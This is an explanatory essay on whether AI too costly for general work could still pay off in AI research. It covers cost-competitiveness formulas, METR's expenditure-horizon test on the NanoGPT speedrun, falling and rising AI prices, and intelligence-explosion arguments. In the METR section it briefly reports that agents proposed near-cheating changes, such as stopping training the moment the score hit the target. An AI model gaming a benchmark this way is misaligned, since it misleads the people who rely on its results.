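# Could AI That Is Too Expensive for General Work Still Speed Up AI Research?

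## The question and the argument behind it

Companies that do AI research, the work of making AI systems better, now give a growing part of it to AI systems. Running these systems ties up expensive computer chips, so a person may still be cheaper for many jobs. Even so, an AI system that costs too much for most jobs might be worth running on AI research. AI could then start to speed up its own development before it made economic sense in most offices.

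Suppose that an AI system costs $500 for each hour of human-equivalent work, meaning the work a competent person does in an hour. That price includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results. An AI system is cost-competitive on a task if it can do the task to a given standard for no more than a human would cost. This system is not cost-competitive with an office worker paid $50 an hour, because it costs ten times as much. But a researcher who costs an employer $1 million a year and works 2,000 hours also costs $500 an hour, so the system is barely cost-competitive on that researcher's work.

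This arithmetic assumes that the system can do the researcher's work, which is a much stronger assumption than that it can do the office worker's. If the system costs as much as the researcher, the company gains from using it only if it wants more research than it can hire people to do, or if the system has another advantage, such as speed.

### What AI research consists of

AI research projects often begin with an idea for a change, such as a different network architecture, a new training algorithm or a better way of selecting data. Researchers write the code, train small models with and without the change, compare the results and try again. The changes that work go into a large training run, which produces the model the company releases. Later work includes fine-tuning the model for particular uses and building "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or carry out long tasks.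 In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought calls all of this "software", to distinguish it from improvements in chips.

The work draws on four main inputs, besides data:

- people, who choose the questions, write and check code, and interpret results;
- inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models (when an AI system writes code for an experiment, it uses inference compute);
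- experimental compute, the computing power for trial training runs and tests of new ideas;
- training compute, the computing power for the final run that produces a finished model.

Little public information exists on how companies divide their money among these inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and another that OpenAI put 10 percent of its 2024 research compute into final training runs and the rest into experiments. They found no public figures for spending on inference compute in research, the budget from which a company would pay for the $500-an-hour system.

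Much of the debate depends on one measure of progress, algorithmic efficiency. It is the inverse of the training compute that developers need to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or roughly two and a half times a year. The example covers only the training needed to reproduce an old capability, so it leaves out new abilities. It also leaves out the cost of running a trained model, which sets the $500 price, although many of the same improvements lower both training and running costs.

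### Where the idea comes from

The statistician Irving John Good made the best-known early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

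In this short form, Good's argument leaves out prices and shortages. It also starts with a machine that beats people at every kind of thinking, so it does not cover a machine worth running on only one kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's view that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Progress could slow down even as machines designed better machines, if new ideas became harder to find or some scarce input held the process back.

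Davidson (2023) later put numbers on the idea in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, using an economic model built around "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. He estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The median in his simulations was about three years. In the model, AI shortens this interval by taking over a growing share of research on software and chips.

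Davidson's model includes a version of the cost question. In the model, AI automates a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to replace the current workers cheaply. The second condition was rarely the obstacle in his simulations, but it is the obstacle almost everywhere for the $500-an-hour system.

Such a system could easily come about because developers can often get better results from a model by letting it work longer on each problem. Davidson himself discusses this effect, citing an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A company could therefore get a high level of ability from a model early by spending heavily on inference, but each hour of the model's work would be expensive.

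Earlier models often treated AI capability as a single number, so a system better at research was also better at everything else. The newest part of the idea is that Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, the ability to do tasks that improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, the ability to do the wide range of tasks the economy pays for. In their model only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithmic efficiency could rise faster and faster while the wider economy changed much less. They call the clean separation a strong simplification, since progress on tasks with easily checked answers would probably also extend to much of mathematics and programming.

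Their split is about what a system can do, whereas the $500-an-hour example is about what a system costs. A system that can do an accountant's work at ten times the accountant's cost becomes useful to accounting firms once its price falls far enough, while one that is good only at improving algorithms isn't useful to them at any price.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a speed-up from expensive AI comes down to four claims:

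1. The cost of an AI system relative to a human differs from task to task, so a system can be too expensive for most tasks and cost-competitive on a few.
2. AI research is among the tasks on which such a system becomes cost-competitive early.
3. Extra research labour of this kind speeds up progress even though other inputs, such as experimental compute, stay scarce.
4. The resulting progress feeds back into AI systems and makes them more capable, cheaper to run, or both.

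Premise 1 is a claim about prices, and the evidence for it comes from wages, the cost of running models and the rate at which models finish tasks correctly. Differences in wages alone produce a wide spread of prices, as the $50 worker and the $500 researcher show, and differences in the standard of work that tasks demand widen it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a cost model for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In that model, the decision to automate depends on labour costs, how proficient the system has to be and the cost of adapting a general system to a particular use.

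Statements from inside companies are harder to interpret. In *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees*, Shibu (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning research at the chip company Nvidia, as saying that compute costs his team far more than its employees do. But the team may well use much of that compute for experiments and training. If so, his remark is weak evidence of what an AI worker costs, though it is consistent with people not being the main expense in the field.

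Premise 2 combines a claim about ability with a claim about value. The evidence on ability comes from tests of AI agents on research tasks, and the evidence on value from researchers' pay and the returns to better models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give several reasons to expect early automation of AI research. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Davidson also expects early automation, and his model assumes that AI needs somewhat less training to automate research on software and chips than to automate the general economy. In his example, AI might already have automated 40 percent of research tasks by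 the time it could readily automate 20 percent of tasks in the economy. Because the model assumes this head start, its results are not evidence for the premise.

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article by the research organisation Epoch AI, accepts that a technology able to fully automate research would be very valuable, but denies that research would be its most valuable use. Premise 2 could still be true, because it requires only that AI research be one of the early uses. The article's more damaging objection is that most of a researcher's tasks are not pure reasoning, and automating them also takes abilities such as agency, the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that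 no publicly known system sets its own research agenda. The $500-an-hour system might therefore match the $1 million researcher on only some tasks, and the comparison of hourly costs would hold only for those.

Premise 3 concerns what happens after a company has bought the extra labour. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: returns diminish as researchers exhaust the easy ideas, experiments require compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes such as long training runs simply take time. Evidence on the strength of these frictions comes mainly from records of how progress responded as companies added staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but they concede that it would be expensive.

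A high price makes this premise harder to satisfy. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as today's systems. At $500 an hour, a million full-time equivalents would cost $1 trillion a year. A $1 billion budget would buy a thousand, which could still be a substantial addition to a company with a few thousand researchers but is far short of millions. The AI researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips, because inference and trial training runs can use the same ones.

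Premise 4 has two parts, capability and cost, and one can improve without the other. Forethought points out that a company that learns to train models more efficiently can either offer the same performance at a lower price or spend as much as before and get a more capable model. Only the first choice directly lowers the $500 price, which would have to fall tenfold to match the $50 worker. The relevant evidence is the record of how much compute and money a fixed level of performance has required, and measurements of how far gains on research tasks carry over to other work.

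### A weak and a strong conclusion

The premises can support a weak conclusion and a much stronger one. The weak conclusion is that AI research advances faster with the expensive system than it would have without it. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support this. The strong conclusion is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. It also depends on premise 4, and on the feedback being strong enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

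Suppose researchers working without AI would need twelve months for each improvement of a certain size, and the $500-an-hour system makes research 30 percent faster. The next improvement then arrives after a little more than nine months. If the one after that takes just as long, only the weak conclusion is true. The strong conclusion requires the intervals to keep shrinking, for example to seven months and then five, while the company keeps the same staff and number of chips. Buying more hours of AI work with new money from investors might also shorten the intervals, but that acceleration would stop when investors stopped providing more money.

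Forethought's analysis of AI that can fully automate AI research similarly separates the initial jump in speed from any further acceleration. People who dispute an "intelligence explosion" may still accept the weak conclusion. From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's feedback is too weak for the strong one, though they believe it is growing. They also note that an acceleration can begin and then fade, as AI runs out of the improvements it is good at finding and the remaining parts of the work limit the speed.

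## When an AI system is too expensive for a task

The example so far has used a single price of $500 an hour to keep the arithmetic simple. For a real system, the cost of getting an hour's worth of acceptable work depends on the task, the standard the work must meet and how much the buyer plans to spend on the problem.

### The cost test

A buyer who can check an AI system's work will usually run the system, check the result and, if it is wrong, run the system again. If half of all attempts succeed, this takes two attempts on average, and if a tenth succeed it takes ten. The buyer pays for both the run and the check each time. The system is therefore cost-competitive on a task if

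(cost per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate ≤ human wage × hours

where the wage is the full cost of the person to the employer, and the hours are the time that person would need. If the left side is larger, the system is too expensive for that task.

Suppose the researcher who costs $500 an hour would need four hours, or $2,000, to make a piece of training code run faster without changing its results. Each attempt by the AI system costs $900 in inference compute, plus $100 to skim the new code and run automatic tests of its speed and correctness. Half of the attempts succeed. The average cost per success is ($900 + $100) / 0.5 = $2,000, or $500 per hour of the researcher's work saved, so the system just breaks even.

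Now suppose the task is to work out why a training run went wrong. It would also take the researcher four hours, each attempt by the system again costs $900, and half of the attempts reach the right explanation. But the explanations cannot be checked automatically, so a researcher has to follow the reasoning and look through the logs for each attempt, which takes two hours and costs $1,000. The average cost per correct explanation is now ($900 + $1,000) / 0.5 = $3,800, or $950 per hour of the researcher's work replaced. To break even, the system would have to be right 95 percent of the time.

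Four hours of work by an office worker paid $50 an hour costs $200. The AI system couldn't compete with that even if it were perfectly reliable and checking its work were free, because a single attempt costs $900.

A higher standard raises the cost of a task because fewer attempts meet it. If the faster code must also run on a second type of chip, and only a quarter of attempts achieve that, the cost of the coding task doubles to $4,000.

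The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. If a bad result gets through, the buyer also pays for the damage, which in some kinds of work can far exceed the cost of the task. People also make mistakes that someone has to find and fix, which raises the right side of the formula. The formula also gives every attempt the same chance of success. That is reasonable for a task with one right answer, but not for an open-ended one such as making a program as fast as possible, where each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. For open-ended tasks, whether the system is too expensive depends on the size of the budget.

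### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own), proposed a measure for open-ended problems called the "expenditure horizon". METR plots performance against the dollars spent on labour, inference compute and experimental compute, once for people and once for an agent. In most tests so far, the agent's curve rises faster at first and then flattens, while the human curve keeps climbing. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross, above which people achieve more than the agent.

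The flattening explains why a company can't double its gains by running a good agent twice. METR compares the process to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement finds those cheaply and then has little left within reach, however much the company spends.

A company that spends up to the expenditure horizon on an agent ends up no better off than if it had hired people from the start. It does better to stop earlier, when the next dollar would buy as much progress from people as from the agent. METR calls the money saved by that point the "cost saving" and considers it somewhat closer to the agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon is, but harder to estimate.

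METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Contestants use the same eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach the same score at predicting text, but they may change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records, most of them set by people, cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

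To draw the human curve, METR estimated the labor cost of making training faster. It interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. It also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the work behind every record from the code and related discussion. These estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR scaled them up. Its final estimate was about 16 hours for each 1 percent, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

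That rate applies to records since January 2025. Earlier records cost only about $200 for each 1 percent, largely because contributors were using techniques that other researchers had already developed. The cost has barely changed since January 2025, even though the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. METR describes this with a standard model of research, in which efficiency A grows at a rate of R × A^(−β). R is research effort, and β measures how much harder each proportional gain becomes as efficiency rises. If A doubles and a 1 percent gain still costs the same, β must be close to zero. METR finds this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

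METR then ran six models as agents, each starting from record 78, a version that trained in about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100 chips for its experiments. METR reran the agents' solutions many times because training times vary and a lucky measurement can look like progress.

The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 percent and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 had a speed-up of about 1 percent and a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun, and concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on its progress.

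The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by the two best models and judged about 70 percent of the ideas good enough to merge, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. Most of them were adjustments to settings. Some of the rejected ideas were close to cheating, such as stopping training the moment the score first reached the target. METR's horizons include all gains that survived the reruns, so a stricter standard would shorten them.

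Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs, and METR suspects that its setup wasted much of that compute. It expects a better setup to cut the cost without changing the horizons much, since the curves had already flattened. The human estimate leaves out compute, but this tilts the comparison towards people only slightly, because the two contributors spent about $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips across some 25 records, or roughly $300 a record.

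The assumed cost of human labour matters much more, as METR's own recalculation shows:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR gives a range because nobody knows how long contributors worked, but the range also shows the effect of wages. If a researcher who costs $500 an hour needed the same 16 hours, each 1 percent would cost $8,000, which is close to the highest assumption. Opus 4.8 would then keep its advantage up to a budget of more than $10,000. A more expensive researcher might also work faster, which would shorten the horizon again.

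METR names several limits to the method. The agents worked alone, whereas in practice people and agents often work together, and a good combination should do better than either alone. The method also suits problems where progress comes in small, regular steps and checking is cheap. The speedrun has both features, and a training run takes less than two minutes. By contrast, a company may learn whether a new method works on its largest models only after spending millions of dollars on training.

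Other conditions could distort the estimates. An AI system had already produced at least one of the earlier records, which leaves fewer easy gains for the next agent. Some of the models may have been trained on the speedrun, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether they were. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out several newer models already on the market, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The results may therefore understate what current agents can do.

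The measure stops working once an agent's returns diminish no faster than people's, because the curves may then never cross. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, AI research would count as automated under many definitions.

### Falling prices and rising costs

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has dropped very quickly, while the cost of using the best AI available has often gone up. Whether the best systems are expensive therefore depends partly on which of these prices one follows.

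In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from a study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes their method. At each date, they took the cheapest model that could reach a given score and calculated what it cost to run, based on the price per token (the word fragments by which providers charge) and all the tokens it used. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter.

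Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives an extreme example from the study. OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent, after a correction for guessing, on a test of doctoral-level science questions for $0.30 a question. About a year and a half later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 700, whereas the study's average rate would give a factor of about 47 over 18 months.

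The cost of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time. On average, it falls by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches that level and the cost is highest, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a new level can charge more until competitors catch up, though the study did not test this.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of prices per token found that they fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

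*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the slowest decline, with quality-adjusted prices per token falling by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The uncertainty range is about 10 to 59 percent, and Zhu's index did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Few customers do that, so most save less.

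Price per token is also an incomplete guide to the cost of a task, because one model may use many more tokens than another to finish the same work. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen, and a November 2026 revision withdrew the earlier result. The paper is therefore no evidence that completed tasks have stopped getting cheaper.

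All of these estimates depend on benchmarks, and developers sometimes train models to do well on particular tests. A model that answers multiple-choice questions cheaply may not do an hour of useful work cheaply. It is hard to dispute that prices are falling, but a buyer can't apply a figure such as 13-fold a year directly to the $500 price.

At the frontier, Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite trend. The price of running the best models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. This doesn't show whether the models were becoming more expensive relative to people. If each year the best agents complete tasks three times as long, at three times the cost, the ratio of their cost to the wages of a person doing the same work stays the same.

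In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at that ratio in December 2025, using a METR chart of how an agent's time horizon grows with spending. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Dividing the cost by the time horizon gives an hourly price to compare with a human software engineer's wage, which was at best $120 an hour on the same chart.

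For each model, Ord found the spending level with the lowest hourly price, which he calls the "sweet spot". These prices ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Beyond the sweet spot, extra spending extends the time horizon less and less, and the hourly price rises. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

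One attempt by o3 at such a task costs $525, and half of the attempts fail, so a completed task costs $1,050 before anyone checks it, compared with $180 for the engineer. At $40 an hour and the same success rate, o3 would cost $80 for each hour of completed work. That would be much cheaper than the engineer, as long as checking the work added little to the cost. o3 is therefore cost-competitive on shorter tasks but too expensive on the longest ones it can manage.

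Ord also saw signs that models with longer time horizons cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but his data are weak. The chart covers only a few models, and METR had to estimate prices for the OpenAI models from those of an older, more expensive one. The true costs of the OpenAI models may have been several times lower.

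His method may also overstate the cost of a typical task. A model's time horizon rises partly because extra money lets it finish some tasks much longer than the horizon. Most shorter tasks don't need a budget that large, so dividing that budget by the horizon gives too high an hourly price. The claim that AI is getting more expensive relative to people is therefore much less certain than the claim that bills at the frontier are rising.

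In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task with more inference compute, spending on inference is often more efficient than spending on further training. It adds that harder tasks often inherently need more steps. Part of the rise in cost therefore comes from larger jobs, for which a person would also charge more.

Prices can fall while costs rise because the two trends concern different abilities. Cottier (2025) explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that models do better the more one spends on running them, while any level of performance they have already reached quickly gets cheaper. If the abilities of the $500-an-hour system become ten times cheaper in a year, they will cost $50 an hour, the same as the office worker. By then, the developer may have a better system that again costs $500 an hour on the hardest tasks it can do.

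How fast prices fall determines how long an AI ability is worth its price only for highly paid work. A drop from $500 to $50 takes about 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, and four and a half years at Zhu's 40 percent a year.

Cheaper inference does not reduce the cost of checking, however. If an attempt at the coding task costs $90 instead of $900, with the same success rate and the same $100 check, the total drops from $2,000 to $380. For the failed training run, where checking costs $1,000, the same change reduces the total only from $3,800 to $2,180. The system would still be more expensive than the researcher for that task, and most of the remaining cost would be people's time spent checking.

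A task often costs much more if it needs the best model than if a slightly weaker one will do. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 80 on its index of coding agents. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75 at about a fifth of the cost per task. Three weeks later OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent, which its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes to greater efficiency.

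A model's developer pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price that customers are charged, which may include a profit margin. It also gives up whatever else the chips could have done, such as serving customers or running experiments. The cost of training matters when the company decides whether to build the model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, that cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year at the frontier since 2020. Once the model exists, the training money is already spent, so it doesn't affect whether another hour of the model's work is worth paying for.

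### Too expensive, withheld or unreliable

The cost test is harder to apply when a company is paying for something other than the finished task. In December 2024 OpenAI ran o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy, and the score rose as the company spent more compute on each puzzle. A person could have solved the puzzles for far less, so by that test o3 was too expensive. But OpenAI was paying to find out what the model could do, which it could not have learned by hiring people to solve the puzzles.

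Unsolved problems raise a different difficulty, because nobody knows how many hours a person would need to solve them. Suppose a developer spends $200,000 on attempts at a list of open mathematics problems and its system solves one. The best available comparison is between that $200,000 and what mathematicians would charge for a similar chance of success. The AI's cost has to include the failed attempts. If the successful run cost $2,000, counting only that run would understate the cost a hundredfold.

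Some systems are missing from ordinary work because their developers withhold them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a high price, but Anthropic also restricted access to it on safety grounds. Companies without access could not buy it at any price, so the fact that they did not use it is no evidence that it cost too much. Anthropic's own staff could still use it for AI research. To an outsider, the model would look like one that is worth its price only for AI research, even though the safety restriction was what kept other companies from using it.

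Other systems go unused because their work isn't good enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If almost no attempt meets the standard, the success rate in the formula is close to zero, which makes even a very cheap system too expensive.

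When checking is cheap, an unreliable system can be run repeatedly until it succeeds, so its unreliability just adds to the cost. Suppose a system succeeds on one attempt in twenty and each attempt costs $50. If an automatic test costs $1 per attempt, a success costs $1,020 on average, less than the $2,000 for four hours of the researcher's time. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $1,000, a success costs $21,000 on average.

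## Why AI research can justify a higher price

The cost test compares an AI system with a person who could do the same task. If that person is available, a company has no reason to pay $5,000 an hour for a system to do work that the person will do for $500 an hour, even if the work saves the company millions. The value of the work matters when the company can't hire such a person, because it then has to choose between paying for the system and leaving the work undone. In that case, the most it should pay is what the work is worth.

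AI research could justify a high price for AI in either of two ways. Researchers are very expensive, so even a costly AI could be cheaper than having them do the same work. Or good researchers may be so scarce that a company would pay more than a normal wage for extra work of the same quality.

### The price of researchers

AI companies compete hard for the best-known researchers. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Meta reportedly offered $100 million signing bonuses in 2025 to hire key people away from rivals. Spread over four years of 2,000 hours each, that comes to $12,500 an hour before salary, 25 times the price of the $500-an-hour system.

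The report covers only a few offers, so it is weak evidence of what most researchers earn. The bonus also pays for more than hours of work. A new recruit may know which methods worked at a rival, may attract former colleagues, and no longer works for a competitor. To replace such a person, an AI system would need the judgement that makes them worth the money. If the $500-an-hour system can take over only the routine coding, the fair comparison is with an ordinary engineer who could write the same code.

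The scarcity of top researchers may matter more than their pay. Davidson told Transformer that the researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits". Higher pay moves these people between companies but does little to increase their number in the short run. The same $100 million would buy 200,000 hours from the $500-an-hour system, or 100 researcher-years, all of it additional labour for the field.

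People below the very top are easier to hire. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, though they caution that total staff is a poor guide to the number of researchers. A company that can double its staff in a year isn't short of people in general. For work that a new recruit could do, the recruit's wage still limits what the company should pay for AI. It can justify paying more only for work that it can't staff at all, or can't staff soon enough.

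High pay isn't unique to AI research either, since some lawyers, surgeons and financial traders also cost more than $500 an hour. The stronger argument is that a developer can use the results of AI research widely.

### What one improvement is worth

An office worker who has processed one batch of invoices has to start again on the next. A researcher who makes a piece of training code faster does the work once, and the company can then use the faster code on every chip that runs it. The value of the work therefore depends on the size of the company's compute bill. If an improvement reduces the compute needed for some activity by a fraction g, and the company spends B dollars a year on that activity, the improvement saves about

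g × B dollars a year.

The same discovery is worth ten times as much to a company with ten times the computing bill, but the labour needed to find it doesn't automatically grow with B. If the company chooses to do more computing rather than spend less, the improvement is still worth at least gB to it, because it could have saved that amount instead.

The best-documented early example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models and described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score each new version. The system stores the programs and scores in a database, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which programs the models will build on next. A fast, cheap model supplies many of the ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. The method works only where a program can score the result, and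 this automatic scoring also keeps the cost of checking low.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, one of the basic calculations in Gemini. This made the kernel, the small program that performs the multiplication on a chip, 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A 23 percent speed-up reduces the kernel's own running time by about 19 percent, so a 1 percent overall reduction implies that the kernel took up about 5 percent of training time, which is the most that any speed-up of the kernel could have saved.

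OpenAI's budget gives a rough idea of what a similar saving would be worth, since Google DeepMind doesn't put a dollar value on its own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. A 1 percent saving on the final runs would be worth about $5 million a year. If the faster kernel saved 1 percent of all research and development compute, the total would be about $50 million a year.

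Such an improvement costs much less to find than it saves. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Suppose the work would take a researcher six weeks, or 240 hours. At $500 an hour, the system would do it for $120,000, about a fortieth of the smaller saving. At $5,000 an hour, it would cost $1.2 million, and the company would still save a net $3.8 million in the first year. That would be a good purchase unless a researcher were free to do the work for $120,000.

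AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning Google's computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are partly idle, so a better match between jobs and machines recovers wasted capacity. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. Google measured the gain across its data centres after putting the rule into use, which makes it better evidence than a simulation alone. But the rule covers all of Google's computing, and AI research is only part of that.

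Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Saving 0.7 percent of that would be worth about $350 million a year. OpenAI may not have the same waste to recover, so this only illustrates how much a small percentage is worth at that scale.

More recent gains are larger. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that the GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote the kernels that serve OpenAI's customers, and that this and its other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own draft model, a smaller model that guesses the next few tokens so that the main model can check them all at once. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, which made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Producing 15 percent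 more tokens on the same chips lowers the cost per token by 13 percent, so g is 0.13 here.

The table applies some of these gains to OpenAI's budgets. The last row uses the $1.8 billion that OpenAI spent on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

| Gain | Annual budget | Saving per year | Hours it would buy at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (AlphaEvolve, training) | $500 million, OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 | $5 million | 10,000 |
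| 1% (AlphaEvolve, training) | $5 billion, OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 | $50 million | 100,000 |
| 0.7% (AlphaEvolve, data centres) | $50 billion, OpenAI's planned compute in 2026 | $350 million | 700,000 |
| 20% (GPT-5.6 Sol, serving) | $1.8 billion, OpenAI's inference in 2024 | $360 million | 720,000 |

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta, an agent that made kernels in production workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster and cut development from weeks to hours. These speed-ups are much bigger than AlphaEvolve's 23 percent, but they can't go into the table unless we know what share of Meta's computing ran on those kernels. Doubling a kernel's speed saves almost nothing overall if it accounts for a thousandth of Meta's computing.

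gB is best treated as an upper estimate of what the AI labour contributed, for three reasons. Engineers might have found the same improvement a little later. If they would have needed another six months, the AI deserves credit for only $2.5 million when the saving is $5 million a year. The saving also ends when the company replaces the model or chip the kernel was written for. Finally, Google, OpenAI and Meta are describing their own successes, and they don't say how much they spent on searches that found nothing.

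Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50 percent efficiency can at best double in speed, whereas other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Most of the gains in the table are of this limited kind. Discovering a better training method might be worth far more, but testing it could require expensive training runs.

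Other businesses can also multiply the value of a single improvement. A better way of planning flights can save fuel across an airline's whole fleet, and a better advertising algorithm can increase all of a search company's sales. A $500-an-hour system might be worth running for these businesses too. This weakens any claim that AI research is unique, but it doesn't weaken premise 2.

### How many copies a developer could run

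A large training run is expensive because it uses a great many chips at once. When the run ends, the developer can usually use many of those chips to run many copies of the model. Adding another copy takes only more chips, while each new human researcher takes years to train.

At $500 an hour, $1 billion buys 2 million hours of work, or a thousand researcher-years. About 230 copies of an AI system, working around the clock at human speed, would provide this in a year. If each copy worked ten times as fast at the same cost per hour of human-equivalent work, 23 copies would be enough.

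The number of copies is often easier to interpret as the share of a company's compute they would use. The scenario AI 2027 includes such a share in its definition of a "superhuman coder", so an AI that could match the best programmers but used most of a company's chips would not qualify. If a company had $50 billion to spend on compute, 5 percent of it, or $2.5 billion, would buy 2,500 researcher-years from the $500-an-hour system, or 25,000 if the price fell to $50.

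These figures treat the whole price as compute, but the $500 also covers the time people spend checking. In the earlier coding example, each successful result took two attempts, each with a $100 check. The two checks took a researcher 24 minutes in total, and the result replaced four hours of work. At that rate, checking 1,000 researcher-years of this kind of work would take about 100 full-time researchers.

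For the failed training run, the AI saves no time overall, because checking its work takes a researcher four hours and saves four. Running more copies wouldn't help, because the same scarce researchers would have to check each copy's work. The number of copies a company can usefully run therefore depends heavily on whether it can check results automatically.

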